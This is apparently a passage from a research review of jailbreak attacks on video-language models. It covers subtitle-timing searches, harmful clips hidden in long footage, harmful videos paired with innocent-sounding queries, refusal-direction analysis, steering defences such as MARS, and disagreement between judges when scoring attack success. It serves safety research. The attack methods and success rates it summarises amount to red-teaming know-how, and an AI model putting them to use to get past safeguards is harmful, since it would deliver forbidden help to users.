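Zhou and colleagues focus mainly on timing. Their attack, TempJail, shows a related conversation and the request as subtitles over matching footage, and an automatic search adjusts how long each subtitle stays on screen. The table compares the tuned version with one that shows every subtitle for the same length of time.

| Model | VLJailbreakBench, equal | VLJailbreakBench, tuned | HADES, equal | HADES, tuned |
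|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 70% | 10% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 90% | 84% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 92% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 90% | 96% | 80% | 98% |
| Average | 68.0% | 89.0% | 63.5% | 90.0% |

On GPT-5, the average over both sets of requests rises from 11% to 71%. On the other three models, it starts high and rises by about 12 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the increase to how the subtitles are arranged over time.

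However, the tuned version also gets many more chances. The search can try up to 30 timings for each request and keeps the most successful, whereas the equal version has only one timing. Suppose that timing had no systematic effect and that each variation was an independent try with an 11% chance of success. After ten tries, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

After 30 tries, it would be 97%, so repetition alone could produce the whole rise to 71%. As with SceneJail, assuming that tries are independent probably overstates the effect of repetition, so the calculation does not rule out an effect of timing.

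Most of the improvement from the timing search came in its first round, which chose the best of ten arbitrary timings with no earlier results to learn from. For Qwen3-VL-Plus, that round raised the success rate from 62% to 90% on VLJailbreakBench and from 60% to 92% on HADES. Two more rounds added only 10 and 4 points, bringing the rates to 100% and 96%. Those rounds also added 20 more tries, so tuning may not account for all of that gain.

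The starting rates of about 60% are also puzzling, because equal timing reached 92% and 80% with the same model. The full search scored 8 and 16 points higher than equal timing.

Individual timings can still produce different answers. With Qwen3-VL-32B on VLJailbreakBench, equal timing succeeded in 52% of cases and a random timing in 68%. The difference is eight requests, and Zhou and colleagues tried three random timings for each combination of model and request set, so chance may account for some of it. They also set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so submitting the same video again should change little. Even a slight change in timing, however, gives the model a new input and another opportunity to fail. An equally trivial change to the background colour might work as well.

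A fair control would give the equal-timing version 30 tries with such trivial changes. Reporting the average result per try would also help. *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (2026), a study of attacks with still images, reports the mean over five trials as a stricter measure and analyses how the number of trials affects the result.

Repeated tries also affect the comparison with earlier attacks. With equal timing, TempJail averages 68.0% and 63.5%, close to the 71.5% and 59.0% that Zhou and colleagues measured for Kang and colleagues' multi-clip attack. On GPT-5, the equal-timing version did worse than reworded frames, which succeeded in 20% and 16% of cases. TempJail's advantage over these attacks therefore comes almost entirely from a search that the others did not have. The tuned rates are still a reasonable indication of the risk from a user who can keep submitting variations of one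 video.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how many frames the model received. At two frames per second, a five-second video supplies ten frames, too few to show all eleven subtitles in TempJail. The attack still succeeded against Qwen3-VL-Plus in 88% of cases on HADES and 96% on VLJailbreakBench. At four frames per second, the rates rose to 96% and 100%, a difference of four requests on HADES and two on VLJailbreakBench. Missing a subtitle or so rarely stopped the attack, presumably because the rest of the conversation made the subject clear.

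### Position in longer footage

The best evidence about position in longer videos comes from tests with harmless questions. In *Video-LevelGauge*, Xia, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on a short clip placed among nine other videos of the same type, with a combined average length of 7.2 minutes. They moved the clip through ten positions and asked the same multiple-choice questions at each one, 1,177 in all. The model always received six frames of the clip, so differences between positions could not come from frame sampling.

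Models differ in how well they answer such questions in the first place, so Xia and colleagues calculated a relative score for each position i:

relative score at i = accuracy with the clip at i / accuracy with the clip alone

A score of 90% means the model kept nine-tenths of its original accuracy after the other videos were added. The gap in the last column is the difference between the highest and lowest relative scores.

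| Model | Accuracy, clip alone | Mean relative score | Gap between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.2% | 89.6% | 12.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.7% | 92.2% | 9.1 points |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 70.0% | 90.7% | 6.3 points |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 74.6% | 93.4% | 3.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.3% | 96.1% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 98.1% | 2.9 points |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered best when the clip was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. Its gap of 12.4 points in relative score corresponds to about 8.5 points of accuracy. With ten positions and this number of questions, a gap of about three points could arise by chance, so position may have no real effect on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Xia and colleagues found the least position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and larger versions of a model were usually less biased than smaller ones.

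Position mattered more in longer footage, and the best position could change with length. Several models, including LLaVA-OneVision, did best at the start of short contexts, worst in the middle of longer ones, and best near the end of the longest. A result from a five-second video is therefore a poor guide to position effects in a video of several minutes, even for the same model.

Newer proprietary models can also cover videos unevenly in summaries depending on their position. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) measured how much of each video's content the summaries covered when a model received two or four videos together. For pairs of short household videos, GPT-5.4 covered the second video considerably less than the first (a directional score of −15%). Its weaker summaries were often generic and left out specific actions or objects.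 With four leisure videos, GPT-5.4 covered the middle ones slightly better than the outer ones when the videos were short and slightly worse when they were long.

The same study suggests that stronger models may show more bias on this measure because they preserve more detail from the positions they favour. This may be why a proprietary model shows a sizeable bias in its summaries but little on multiple-choice questions, which direct it to a particular scene, whereas a summary can leave scenes out. A vague sentence about the part of a cartoon that contains a harmful clip could be enough to hide the clip from a parent who relies on the summary.

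The effect of position bias on refusals is harder to predict. If a model understands the middle of a video poorly, it should omit harmful clips more often when they are placed there. But if a user writes a request into the middle, the model may fail to read it and so give no harmful help, or it may read enough to answer without recognising that the request is harmful. We can't tell from accuracy on harmless questions which of these will happen.

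Experiments with text are closer to the design that video research needs. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) mixed hateful, offensive or toxic sentences with harmless ones and varied the length of the input, the share of harmful sentences and their position. Models identified the harmful sentences less accurately in longer, mixed inputs, and their accuracy also depended on where those sentences appeared. However, the experiments tested the text counterpart of omission and gave the models no harmful request to refuse.

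No published study appears to have varied the position of a harmful clip or request within minutes of benign footage and measured how often models refuse. Cao and colleagues inserted clips at random points, but they measured how often models failed to mention them, and their rates average over all positions. They also note that researchers often call a model a long-video system after testing it on videos that last from several tens of seconds to two minutes. In their follow-up, they present samplers meant for videos of up to several tens of minutes and leave hour-long footage to future work.

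Such a study could adapt the method of Xia and colleagues. The experimenter would keep the number of frames from the harmful clip constant and vary the amount of harmless footage and the clip's position independently. For each video, the experimenter would ask the model what the clip shows and, in a separate conversation, ask it for the forbidden help. A safe response to the request for help would mean little if the model's description showed that it had missed the clip.

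## Why a model that sees the harm may still answer

A model can describe footage correctly and still give harmful help. Liu and colleagues found that harmful help is more likely when the typed question sounds innocent. They gave 24 models the same videos with either harmful or benign queries. On average, 39.1% of the answers to harmful queries were harmful, compared with 67.2% of the answers to benign ones.

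### The same footage with two queries

To build their benchmark, Liu and colleagues collected harmful requests from existing test sets and had three language models write more, covering 13 categories and 48 subcategories of harm. A language model then wrote the benign version of each request. To make each ten-second video, they generated a still picture of the subject, had GPT-4o describe how the subject might move, and gave both to a video generator. People checked the output of every stage and revised anything that failed to convey the intended harm.

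All 24 models gave harmful answers more often to the benign queries than to the harmful ones, but the size of the increase varied. The rate rose from 7.9% to 23.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 14.8% to 43.3% for GPT-4o. For LLaVA-Video-7B it rose only from 77.7% to 84.5%, since that model already complied with most of the harmful queries. This pattern makes sense if models refuse mainly because of harmful wording, since switching to innocent wording would then have little effect on a model that is not very sensitive to wording.

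The average rate rose from 17.4% to 46.7% for violent crime, compared with 73.7% to 80.2% for specialised advice, so low-risk requests for specialised advice do not explain the gap.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. In June 2026, D'Incà and colleagues gave the same videos with benign queries to four newer open models. InternVL3.5 refused 4.7% of them, Qwen3.5 refused 26.2%, and Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL each refused 28.8%. Some of the remaining answers were probably harmless, but refusals were still uncommon. Refusal rates also varied by subject, with Qwen3-VL refusing 46.9% of the requests about violent crime and 10.4% of those about defamation.

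Wording affects refusals for still images as well as video. D'Incà and colleagues also tested five models on harmful pictures from HADES, first with the original harmful instruction and then with a neutral one. The refusal rate fell from 89.4% to 17.2% for Molmo2 and from 94.7% to 62.0% for Qwen3-VL. A good explanation should therefore not depend on motion or frame sampling.

### Three possible explanations

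The model may answer for any of three reasons, which lead to different predictions. It may fail to perceive the harm. It may perceive the harm at an early stage, but the signal may fade before it composes its answer. Or it may understand the footage, but that understanding may not trigger a refusal.

| Explanation | Does the visual encoder detect the harm? | Can the model describe it? | Likely remedy |
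|---|---|---|---|
| Failed perception | No | No | More frames or sharper ones |
| Faded signal | Yes | Poorly | Less compression, more weight on visual tokens |
| Untriggered refusal | Yes | Yes | Safety training that covers footage |

Failed perception probably doesn't explain most harmful answers to benign queries. Suppose again that sourdough is the forbidden subject, and a user asks how to make what the person in the video is making. To give forbidden help, the model has to recognise the sourdough. If it detects only someone in a kitchen, it will probably give a vague answer or a recipe for something else. A harmful answer is therefore evidence that the model identified the subject, though it may not have classified it as forbidden.

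Larger models did no better against the attack. Liu and colleagues measured attack success rates on benign queries of 68.7%, 73.2% and 74.0% for Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o gave harmful answers more often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini (43.3% against 35.9%). Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models comply more often because they follow complex instructions better. Better perception might also increase compliance, which would fit the rise in harmful answers when models received more frames of the same video.

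### What the visual encoder detects

Cao and colleagues tested whether the signal of harm fades inside LLaVA-Video-7B by comparing the model with SigLIP, its visual encoder. For each of three categories of harm, they used 100 ordinary videos and 100 with an inserted harmful clip. They applied a probe, a simple yes/no classifier, to the encoder's output and compared its accuracy with the full model's on the same inputs.

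The full model and the encoder recognised ordinary videos about equally well, but the full model did much worse on harmful videos in all three categories. Frame sampling can't explain this difference because both received the same frames. Cao and colleagues attribute it to the language model's weak use of visual tokens, and cite similar findings for still images, where encoders tested alone outperformed full models on visual tasks.

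The result is good evidence that some information is lost or goes unused after the encoder, but it does not show where. Merging neighbouring patches could account for part of the loss. The comparison may also favour the encoder, because a probe answers only one question and can have a decision threshold suited to it, while the full model has to produce the word "yes" through the same process it uses for every other question.

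The small number of clips is another limitation. The main experiment used ten harmful clips per category, and if the encoder test drew on the same ones, each clip appeared in about ten of the 100 harmful videos. A probe fitted to some of these videos could learn to recognise particular clips instead of violence in general. A test with unseen clips and several models would give a better estimate of how much information the later stages lose.

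The encoder test concerns omission, however, and not refusal.

### Models that can describe the harm

Zhang and colleagues examined refusal more directly in V-DEAL, which compares a model's behaviour, its understanding of the video and its internal states. They used the six open models and 5,020 videos from their comparison with text, taking eight frames from each video.

Replacing the harmful query with a benign one raised the average attack success rate from 35.8% to 48.3% and cut the refusal rate from 53.1% to 14.2%. Safe answers that were not refusals rose from about 11% to 37%, so roughly two-thirds of the lost refusals became harmless answers. MiniCPM-V-4.5 almost stopped refusing, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 64.2% to 55.2%.

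Zhang and colleagues measured understanding by asking each model about the setting, visible weapons, physical contact and the number of people. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 96%. The models also wrote short summaries. A judge model compared these with a stronger model's summaries and gave them an average score of 3.46 out of 5.

These tests are only indirect evidence that a model recognises harm. A model can correctly count two people indoors without recognising that they are forging a passport. It can also achieve high accuracy by giving common answers such as "no weapon". On weapons, all six models were at least 95.9% accurate, but their macro-F1 scores, which give rare and common answers equal weight, were between 0.73 and 0.81. The reference labels came from another model, which had also received the video's category and both queries.

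A further, more relevant check on 300 videos compared each model's account of the harmful intent with a reference explanation. Of the 1,800 answers, 1,619 (89.9%) matched at least partly. The table combines these results with the answers to benign queries.

| Model | Refusal rate | Attack success rate | Intent recognised | Minimum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 59.1% | 82.3% | 41% |
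| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.8% | 42.7% | 86.0% | 29% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 19.4% | 36.1% | 92.7% | 29% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.1% | 49.1% | 89.3% | 38% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 19.3% | 47.8% | 95.7% | 43% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 2.9% | 55.2% | 93.7% | 49% |

The last column is a calculation. If a model gives harmful answers for a share A of the videos and can recognise the intent in a share R, the two groups must overlap by at least:

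A + R − 1

For at least about 43% of the videos (0.478 + 0.957 − 1), MiniCPM-o-4.5 could recognise the intent and still gave a harmful answer. Even if every video it misunderstood led to a harmful answer, most of its harmful answers would still concern videos whose intent it could recognise. The calculation assumes that the 300 videos are representative of all 5,020 and counts a partial match as recognition, so the true overlap could be smaller.

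Failure to perceive the harm therefore can't be the main reason these models answer. The results show less clearly whether the harm signal faded or was present but didn't trigger a refusal. The models showed their understanding when a prompt asked for it, and the example of the labelling prompt printed by Zhang and colleagues tells the model that the video comes from a benchmark of harmful content. A model might recognise harm when told to expect it, yet make little use of the same information when answering an ordinary question.

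### Refusal as a direction

Researchers can also look inside the model as it processes the query. At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which often contains several thousand numbers. Inputs that the model treats alike tend to have similar hidden states.

A refusal direction is the average difference between the hidden states for inputs that a model refuses and for inputs that it answers. If μ_ref is the average for refused inputs and μ_ans the average for the others, the direction is:

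d = (μ_ref − μ_ans) / |μ_ref − μ_ans|

The division gives d a length of 1. To score a new input with hidden state h, the researcher takes the dot product h·d, multiplying the matching numbers in h and d and adding the results. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, if refused inputs average (5, 2) and answered ones average (1, 2), the direction is (1, 0), and an input at (4, 7) scores 4. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

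Zhang and colleagues estimated the direction from separate sets of text and image examples. They then scored 1,250 inputs in each of four conditions, averaging over the four layers that best separated refusals from other answers.

| Model | Harmful query alone | Harmful video, harmful query | Harmful video, benign query | Benign query alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.08 | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
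| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 30.88 | 27.27 | 20.70 | 18.17 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.69 | 30.15 | −0.16 | −19.29 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 41.97 | 49.25 | 10.79 | −8.13 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 23.94 | 16.95 | 9.72 | 4.16 |

The scale differs between models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In all six models, a harmful video with a benign query scored lower than either a harmful query alone or the same video with a harmful query, although the second difference was tiny in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Harmful text moves the hidden state towards refusal more than harmful footage does, which fits the models' behaviour.

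In four models, adding the harmful video to a benign query raised the score. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the harmful footage has some effect on the refusal signal. But the comparison did not include a harmless video, so the rise might come from adding any video. The offset that D'Incà and colleagues found for still images has this effect, moving both safe and unsafe pictures towards refusal.

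The score is also an imperfect predictor of whether a model will refuse. In InternVL3.5-8B, adding the video to a harmful query raised the average score from 3.69 to 30.15, but the refusal rate fell from 82.7% to 53.1%. If the score measured only the tendency to refuse, the refusal rate should have risen too.

The score separates refusals from other answers better when only video inputs are compared. Zhang and colleagues measured this separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused input scores higher than a randomly chosen input that the model did not refuse. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. However, the best 5% of randomly chosen directions also reached at least 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model. The learned direction therefore carries information about refusal, though less than its AUC alone might suggest.

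A low refusal score does not show whether the model detected the harm. D'Incà and colleagues cite earlier research which found that text models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Harmful footage could therefore produce a strong harm signal but a weak refusal signal. To tell whether the harm signal faded or stayed strong without triggering a refusal, researchers would have to measure both signals while the model answers the benign query.

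### Similarity to harmless inputs

Wang, He and colleagues compared the hidden states of harmful and harmless inputs using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their size:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 because the second is twice the first. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, it is 0.

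They took 160 harmful requests and had a language model write a harmless counterpart to each. They presented every request as a typographic image and as a repeated-frame video. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity between the tested model's last-layer hidden states for the two inputs, and the probability that it would begin its answer to the harmful one with a refusal phrase.

The models were less likely to refuse a harmful input the more closely it resembled its harmless counterpart. For videos, the correlation between similarity and the logarithm of the refusal probability was −0.56 in Qwen2-VL and −0.83 in Qwen2.5-VL. For single images, it was −0.68 and −0.85. On average, the harmful videos were closer to harmless videos than the harmful images were to harmless images. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that this makes the harmful videos harder to detect.

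The correlations are strong, but they may be weak evidence about the cause. At the last layer, the model is about to choose its next word, so a hidden state that will produce "I am sorry" must differ from one that will produce an ordinary answer. Some negative correlation is therefore almost inevitable. The severity of the request could also affect both measures. A request for health advice may closely resemble its permitted version and rarely lead to a refusal, while a request for malware differs more from its harmless counterpart and leads to more refusals.

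Their attack selects rewordings that resemble safe inputs, which provides a weak test of the causal claim. In the ablation, this selection added only about three percentage points. But they measured resemblance with a separate image model, so the test did not directly manipulate the similarity they had found to correlate with refusal.

Kang and colleagues used principal component analysis for a similar purpose. This method finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Keeping only the top two lets researchers plot hidden states with thousands of numbers on a flat chart. This discards much of the variation, and the remaining directions may not be the ones that affect behaviour.

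Kang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of four models for 100 harmful inputs that the model had refused and 100 harmless videos about subjects such as cooking and gardening, and the two groups separated. They then added inputs for 100 harmful queries with one to four clips each. These inputs moved from the harmful group towards the harmless one as the number of clips increased. The researchers conclude that varied footage makes it harder for a model to recognise harm consistently.

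The chart supports a narrower conclusion. The model had refused every input in the harmful group, so the distance between the groups may reflect refusal instead of harmfulness. If so, the shift mostly repeats the finding that models refuse less often when given more clips. The harmless videos also had different typed prompts, which could separate the groups further. There is also no measure of the size of the shift, even though extra clips hardly changed the behaviour of some of these models, such as LLaVA-Video-7B.

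### Strengthening the refusal signal

These correlations cannot show whether internal signals of harm control refusal, but an experiment that changes the model's internal state can test this. Such an experiment is needed because *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) found that, in image models, internal signals that detect harm almost perfectly need not control refusal.

D'Incà and colleagues intervened with a method called MARS, which strengthens refusal in a model without retraining it. They estimated a refusal direction from up to 100 harmful text instructions that the model refused and up to 100 harmless ones that it answered. Next, they measured the model's average hidden state for randomly coloured images, which have no meaning but produce the general offset of a picture. For each new input, MARS subtracts this average from the hidden state h to obtain h_c, and then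 calculates h_c·d. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the published formulas reduce to:

- If h_c·d is above zero, replace h with h + r·d.
- Otherwise, leave h unchanged.

Here r is the distance from h_c to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused instructions and one for answered instructions. MARS pushes even an input just above zero fully towards refusal, so it acts much like a switch. It makes this change at a single layer, also chosen using text examples.

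| Model | Harmful videos refused, untreated | Harmful videos refused, MARS | Safe images refused, untreated | Safe images refused, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 28.8% | 69.2% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.8% | 88.2% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 26.2% | 78.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 0.5% | 10.3% |

MARS raised refusals of harmful videos by 40 to 59 percentage points in the first three models. (For Molmo2, a breakdown by category gives 67.8% instead of 69.2%, which makes little difference.) MARS uses no video data, so these models can evidently refuse footage through a mechanism they learned from text. This is the best evidence that the models have a refusal mechanism that harmful video normally fails to trigger, and it counts against the view that safety learned from text does not transfer to video at all.

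The evidence would be stronger with harmless videos as a control. If videos in general produce a different offset from coloured images, many harmless videos could also end up above zero, and the model would refuse them too. This risk is considerable, because without the correction for coloured images, MARS made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of safe images. The selective effect is well supported for still images, where MARS raised refusals of unsafe images to 51–78% in these four models and kept refusals of safe ones at or below about 10%. For video, the main hint of selectivity is that the refusal rate varied by category, ranging in Qwen3-VL from 65% for sexual content to 99% for indiscriminate weapons.

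The treatment also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, from 50.8% to 38.2%, and on a harder version from 35.6% to 24.5%. The other three models kept their accuracy. A model that rarely refuses safe pictures after the treatment may therefore still have become less useful.

InternVL3.5 is the exception on video, where its refusal rate rose by only seven points. D'Incà and colleagues point out that this was still a 2.5-fold increase, in line with the other models, but the model did not refuse about 88% of the harmful requests. They do not identify a cause. A missing refusal direction is unlikely, since the same treatment raised this model's refusals of unsafe images from 11.2% to 70.4%.

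Coloured still images may be a poor estimate of the offset that videos produce in InternVL3.5. Many harmful videos could then fall below zero, where MARS does nothing. Repeating the correction with plain-coloured videos would be an easy check. Alternatively, the model may represent harmful footage along a different direction. SASA, a trained comparison method that uses a classifier on the model's internal states, achieved a refusal rate of 76.9% on the same videos. This suggests that those states contain information about the harm, unless the classifier flags most videos regardless of content.

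Zhang and colleagues instead used the prompt to instruct the model to summarise the visual evidence in words and consider it before deciding whether to answer. On half of the harmful videos with benign queries, the average attack success rate fell to 0.8%, from 48.3% in the main test. Adding eight worked examples reduced it to 0.09%. The rate for InternVL3.5-8B fell from 49.1% to 2.2% without examples, so this model can apparently use visual evidence of harm once it has described that evidence in words.

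A general warning had much less effect in an earlier test. Liu and colleagues told InternVL2.5-78B to avoid harmful content in text or pictures, and its attack success rate on their benchmark fell by only 17.2% in relative terms. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and prompts were different. Describing the footage first may help because it turns visual harm into text, which models have learned to refuse.

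The prompt also told the models to look for harm, so the improvement could partly come from closer attention to the video. That would be consistent with a faded signal as well as an untriggered refusal. The test contained only harmful videos, so it could not show whether the models would also refuse harmless ones. With the eight examples, InternVideo2.5-8B refused all 2,510 inputs, as would a model that had learned to refuse everything.

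### Different causes for inserted clips and written requests

When harmful clips are inserted into ordinary footage, the evidence suggests that models omit them because they fail to perceive them or because the signal fades. Frame sampling skips some clips entirely. Others reach the model in a frame or two and still go unreported, but omission falls sharply when a sampler supplies more frames of the same clip, as expected if the signal was too weak. The encoder test and the examples in which a model answered "yes" but described the wrong scene also fit this explanation. An untriggered refusal does not explain omission, because the user has asked an honest question and needs an accurate report. Treatments such as MARS might make a model decline to discuss the video without telling the user what is in it.

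The idea that a model recognises harm without this triggering a refusal fits requests written in the video much better. The model must read the request to answer it, and when experimenters removed the visible text, the same prompt and footage produced no harmful answers. The target models Chen and colleagues tested could also classify nearly all complete written requests as unsafe, but did not apply that judgement when asked to answer them. Requests split across frames are a partial exception, because a model may join the pieces only as it composes its reply.

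The cause is less clear when the footage is harmful but the query is benign. Most models can identify the harmful intent when asked, and strengthening a refusal direction learned from text often makes them decline. The most likely main cause is therefore that recognizing harm doesn't trigger a refusal, but a faded harm signal may contribute, especially in InternVL3.5. To test this directly, researchers could measure harmfulness and refusal separately in the hidden states while the model answers, using harmless videos with the same queries as a control. If the harm signal were as strong as when the model describes the video, but the refusal signal were weak, fading could be ruled out.

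## How success is judged and why reported rates differ

Many of these experiments include Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the attack success rates reported for it differ widely. The lowest rate below comes from *Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from the 23-model benchmark. *Risk Awareness Injection* tests a defence that strengthens signs of danger in the visual tokens, and the rate is for the model without that defence.

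| Study | Input | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Harmful video, benign query | Qwen2.5-72B's average rating is above 2.85 out of 5 | 68.7% |
| *Risk Awareness Injection* | Same benchmark, plus a safety prompt | No refusal phrase, and Qwen 3 labels the answer unsafe | 33.05% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful video, benign query, three benchmarks | A judge model labels the answer harmful | 42.7% |
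| Wang, He and colleagues | Reworded request written in the frames | Llama Guard 3 labels the answer unsafe | 37.1% |
| Kang and colleagues | Four clips with a written request | GPT-4o-mini gives 5 out of 5 | 80.3% |

These percentages do not rank the attacks. Each study has its own rule for success, and most have their own requests, prompts and videos.

### How often judges agree with people

Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. Forty people with AI expertise labelled 1,132 answers from four large models as harmful or safe. At least three people labelled each answer, and the majority decided. The researchers then compared seven automatic methods with these labels.

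Keyword matching counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. Beaver-Dam, HarmBench and Llama Guard 3 are classifiers for harmful text, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are general models that follow written instructions for judging answers.

| Judge | Agrees with people | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers called harmful | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
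| Keyword matching | 76.5% | 0.7% | 46.4% | 73% |
| Beaver-Dam | 69.6% | 51.5% | 9.1% | 29% |
| HarmBench | 77.1% | 43.0% | 2.7% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.5% | 28.6% | 12.2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 3.9% | 19.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.4% | 4.7% | 18.4% | 57% |
| Calibrated score | 91.0% | 5.8% | 12.3% | 53% |

The last column is a calculation. If people consider a share π of the answers harmful, and a judge misses a share m of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, it reports:

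π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

The agreement figures imply that π was about 0.5. For Llama Guard 3, the result is 0.5 × 0.714 + 0.5 × 0.122, or about 0.42. A paper could therefore report an attack success rate of 29% or 73% for the same set of answers, half of which people judged harmful.

Running the formula backwards cannot reliably correct published rates, because a judge's error rates vary with the answers being scored. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on harmful queries was 7.8%, below the calibrated score's 12.3% false-alarm rate, so the correction would give a negative number of harmful answers. Most likely, the judge produces fewer false alarms on that model because plain refusals are easy to recognise. Llama Guard 3 is also inconsistent. It undercounts harm in this comparison but labelled slightly more of the SceneJail answers harmful than people did.

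The two judges that Wang, He and colleagues used show the effect on a single experiment.

| Attack | Qwen2-VL, Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2-VL, GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-VL, Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, one image | 31.8% | 42.9% | 25.7% | 36.1% |
| FigStep, repeated frame | 34.1% | 45.7% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| Reworded frames | 44.1% | 49.4% | 37.1% | 44.0% |

The judges differ by 10 to 13 points on the two FigStep attacks but only 5 to 7 on the reworded frames, so no fixed correction would convert one judge's rates into another's. They rank the three attacks in the same order, however, so a ranking within one paper is safer to rely on than the paper's percentages.

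Newer judges may be better. In *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that includes some video tasks, GPT-5 agreed with three security researchers in 290 of 300 cases. But GPT-5 received a description of each attack's goal, which probably makes judging easier than it is for an open-ended answer.

### Ratings and thresholds

The calibrated score in the comparison is Liu and colleagues' own method. Qwen2.5-72B rates an answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), but the researchers don't simply take the rating it prints. They use the probability p(k) that it assigns to each rating k, and calculate the expected value:

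score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

An answer counts as a successful attack if its score is above 2.85. Suppose sourdough is the forbidden subject and a model explains how to keep a starter but leaves out the baking. The judge might assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30 to ratings 1 through 5. The score is the average rating weighted by these probabilities, which is 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.80 + 1.50 = 2.95, so the answer counts as a successful attack even though the most likely rating is 1. If the judge moved 0.10 of probability from rating 5 to rating 1, the score would be 2.55 and the answer would not count as a successful attack.

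Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by dividing the labelled answers into five groups, picking the best value on four and checking it on the fifth, and repeating this until each group had been the check. The score outperforms Qwen2.5-72B's ordinary verdict because it produces fewer false alarms. The threshold of 2.85 suits this judge and these answers, and another judge would need its own.

Kang and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it is rated 5, for full compliance. A 4 is for prohibited content that does not directly do what the user asked, and a 3 is for a harmless answer with no warning. An answer that a judge was certain deserved a 4 would count as a success under Liu and colleagues' rule but not under this one. For any given set of answers, the stricter rule can lower the rate but not raise it. Kang and colleagues still report the highest rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probably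 because their typed prompts were designed to get past refusals.

They also compared their judge's ratings with those of ten people on 200 answers. The correlation between the judge and the people was 0.62, compared with 0.77 between the people themselves. This is reasonable agreement, but correlation is a poor test of a judge when success depends on a single cut-off score. A judge that gave a 5 wherever people gave a 4 could correlate strongly with them and still count far more answers as successes.

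### Two baselines for one benchmark

The rates of 68.7% and 33.05% need more explanation, because both are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the benign queries of Video-SafetyBench.

| Category | Liu and colleagues | *Risk Awareness Injection* |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised advice | 78.1% | 0% |
| Intellectual property | 84.4% | 11.5% |
| Privacy | 86.5% | 27.1% |
| Elections | 78.8% | 28.8% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 77.0% | 43.0% |
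| Violent crime | 41.7% | 19.8% |
| Hate | 42.0% | 53.0% |
| All 13 categories | 68.7% | 33.05% |

Different test items probably don't explain the gap. *Risk Awareness Injection* gives the benchmark's size as 4,590 pairs instead of 2,264, but its rates for this model on benign queries fit the original category sizes. For example, 19.79% for violent crime is 19 videos out of 96, and 28.75% for elections is 23 out of 80. Its overall rate is a plain average of the 13 categories, but averaging the original results the same way would only raise the overall rate from 68.7% to 68.9%. Chance can't explain the gap either, since the margin of error with 1,132 videos is about three points.

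The set-ups differ in at least three ways. *Risk Awareness Injection* gives every model a safety prompt that lists six kinds of forbidden content to refuse. It counts any answer with a refusal phrase as safe, and Qwen 3 judges the remaining answers against a list of unsafe content.

The safety prompt must explain some of the gap, though similar prompts have had modest effects elsewhere. One lowered the rate for InternVL2.5-78B on this benchmark by 17% in relative terms, and another lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate in Kang and colleagues' experiment from 80.3% to 70.5%. Reductions of that size would bring 68.7% down to between 57% and 60%. The prompt used here is longer and more forceful, so it may have had a larger effect. The keyword step probably matters little, because keyword matching missed only 0.7% of harmful answers in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The result should be similar here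 if the two lists of phrases are alike.

The judge's list looks more important. It covers crime, hate, self-harm, sexual content and leaked personal data, but does not clearly include specialised advice, intellectual property, defamation or elections. The rate in those four categories is on average 59 points lower than in the original, compared with 26 points lower in the other nine, so the four account for about half of the total gap.

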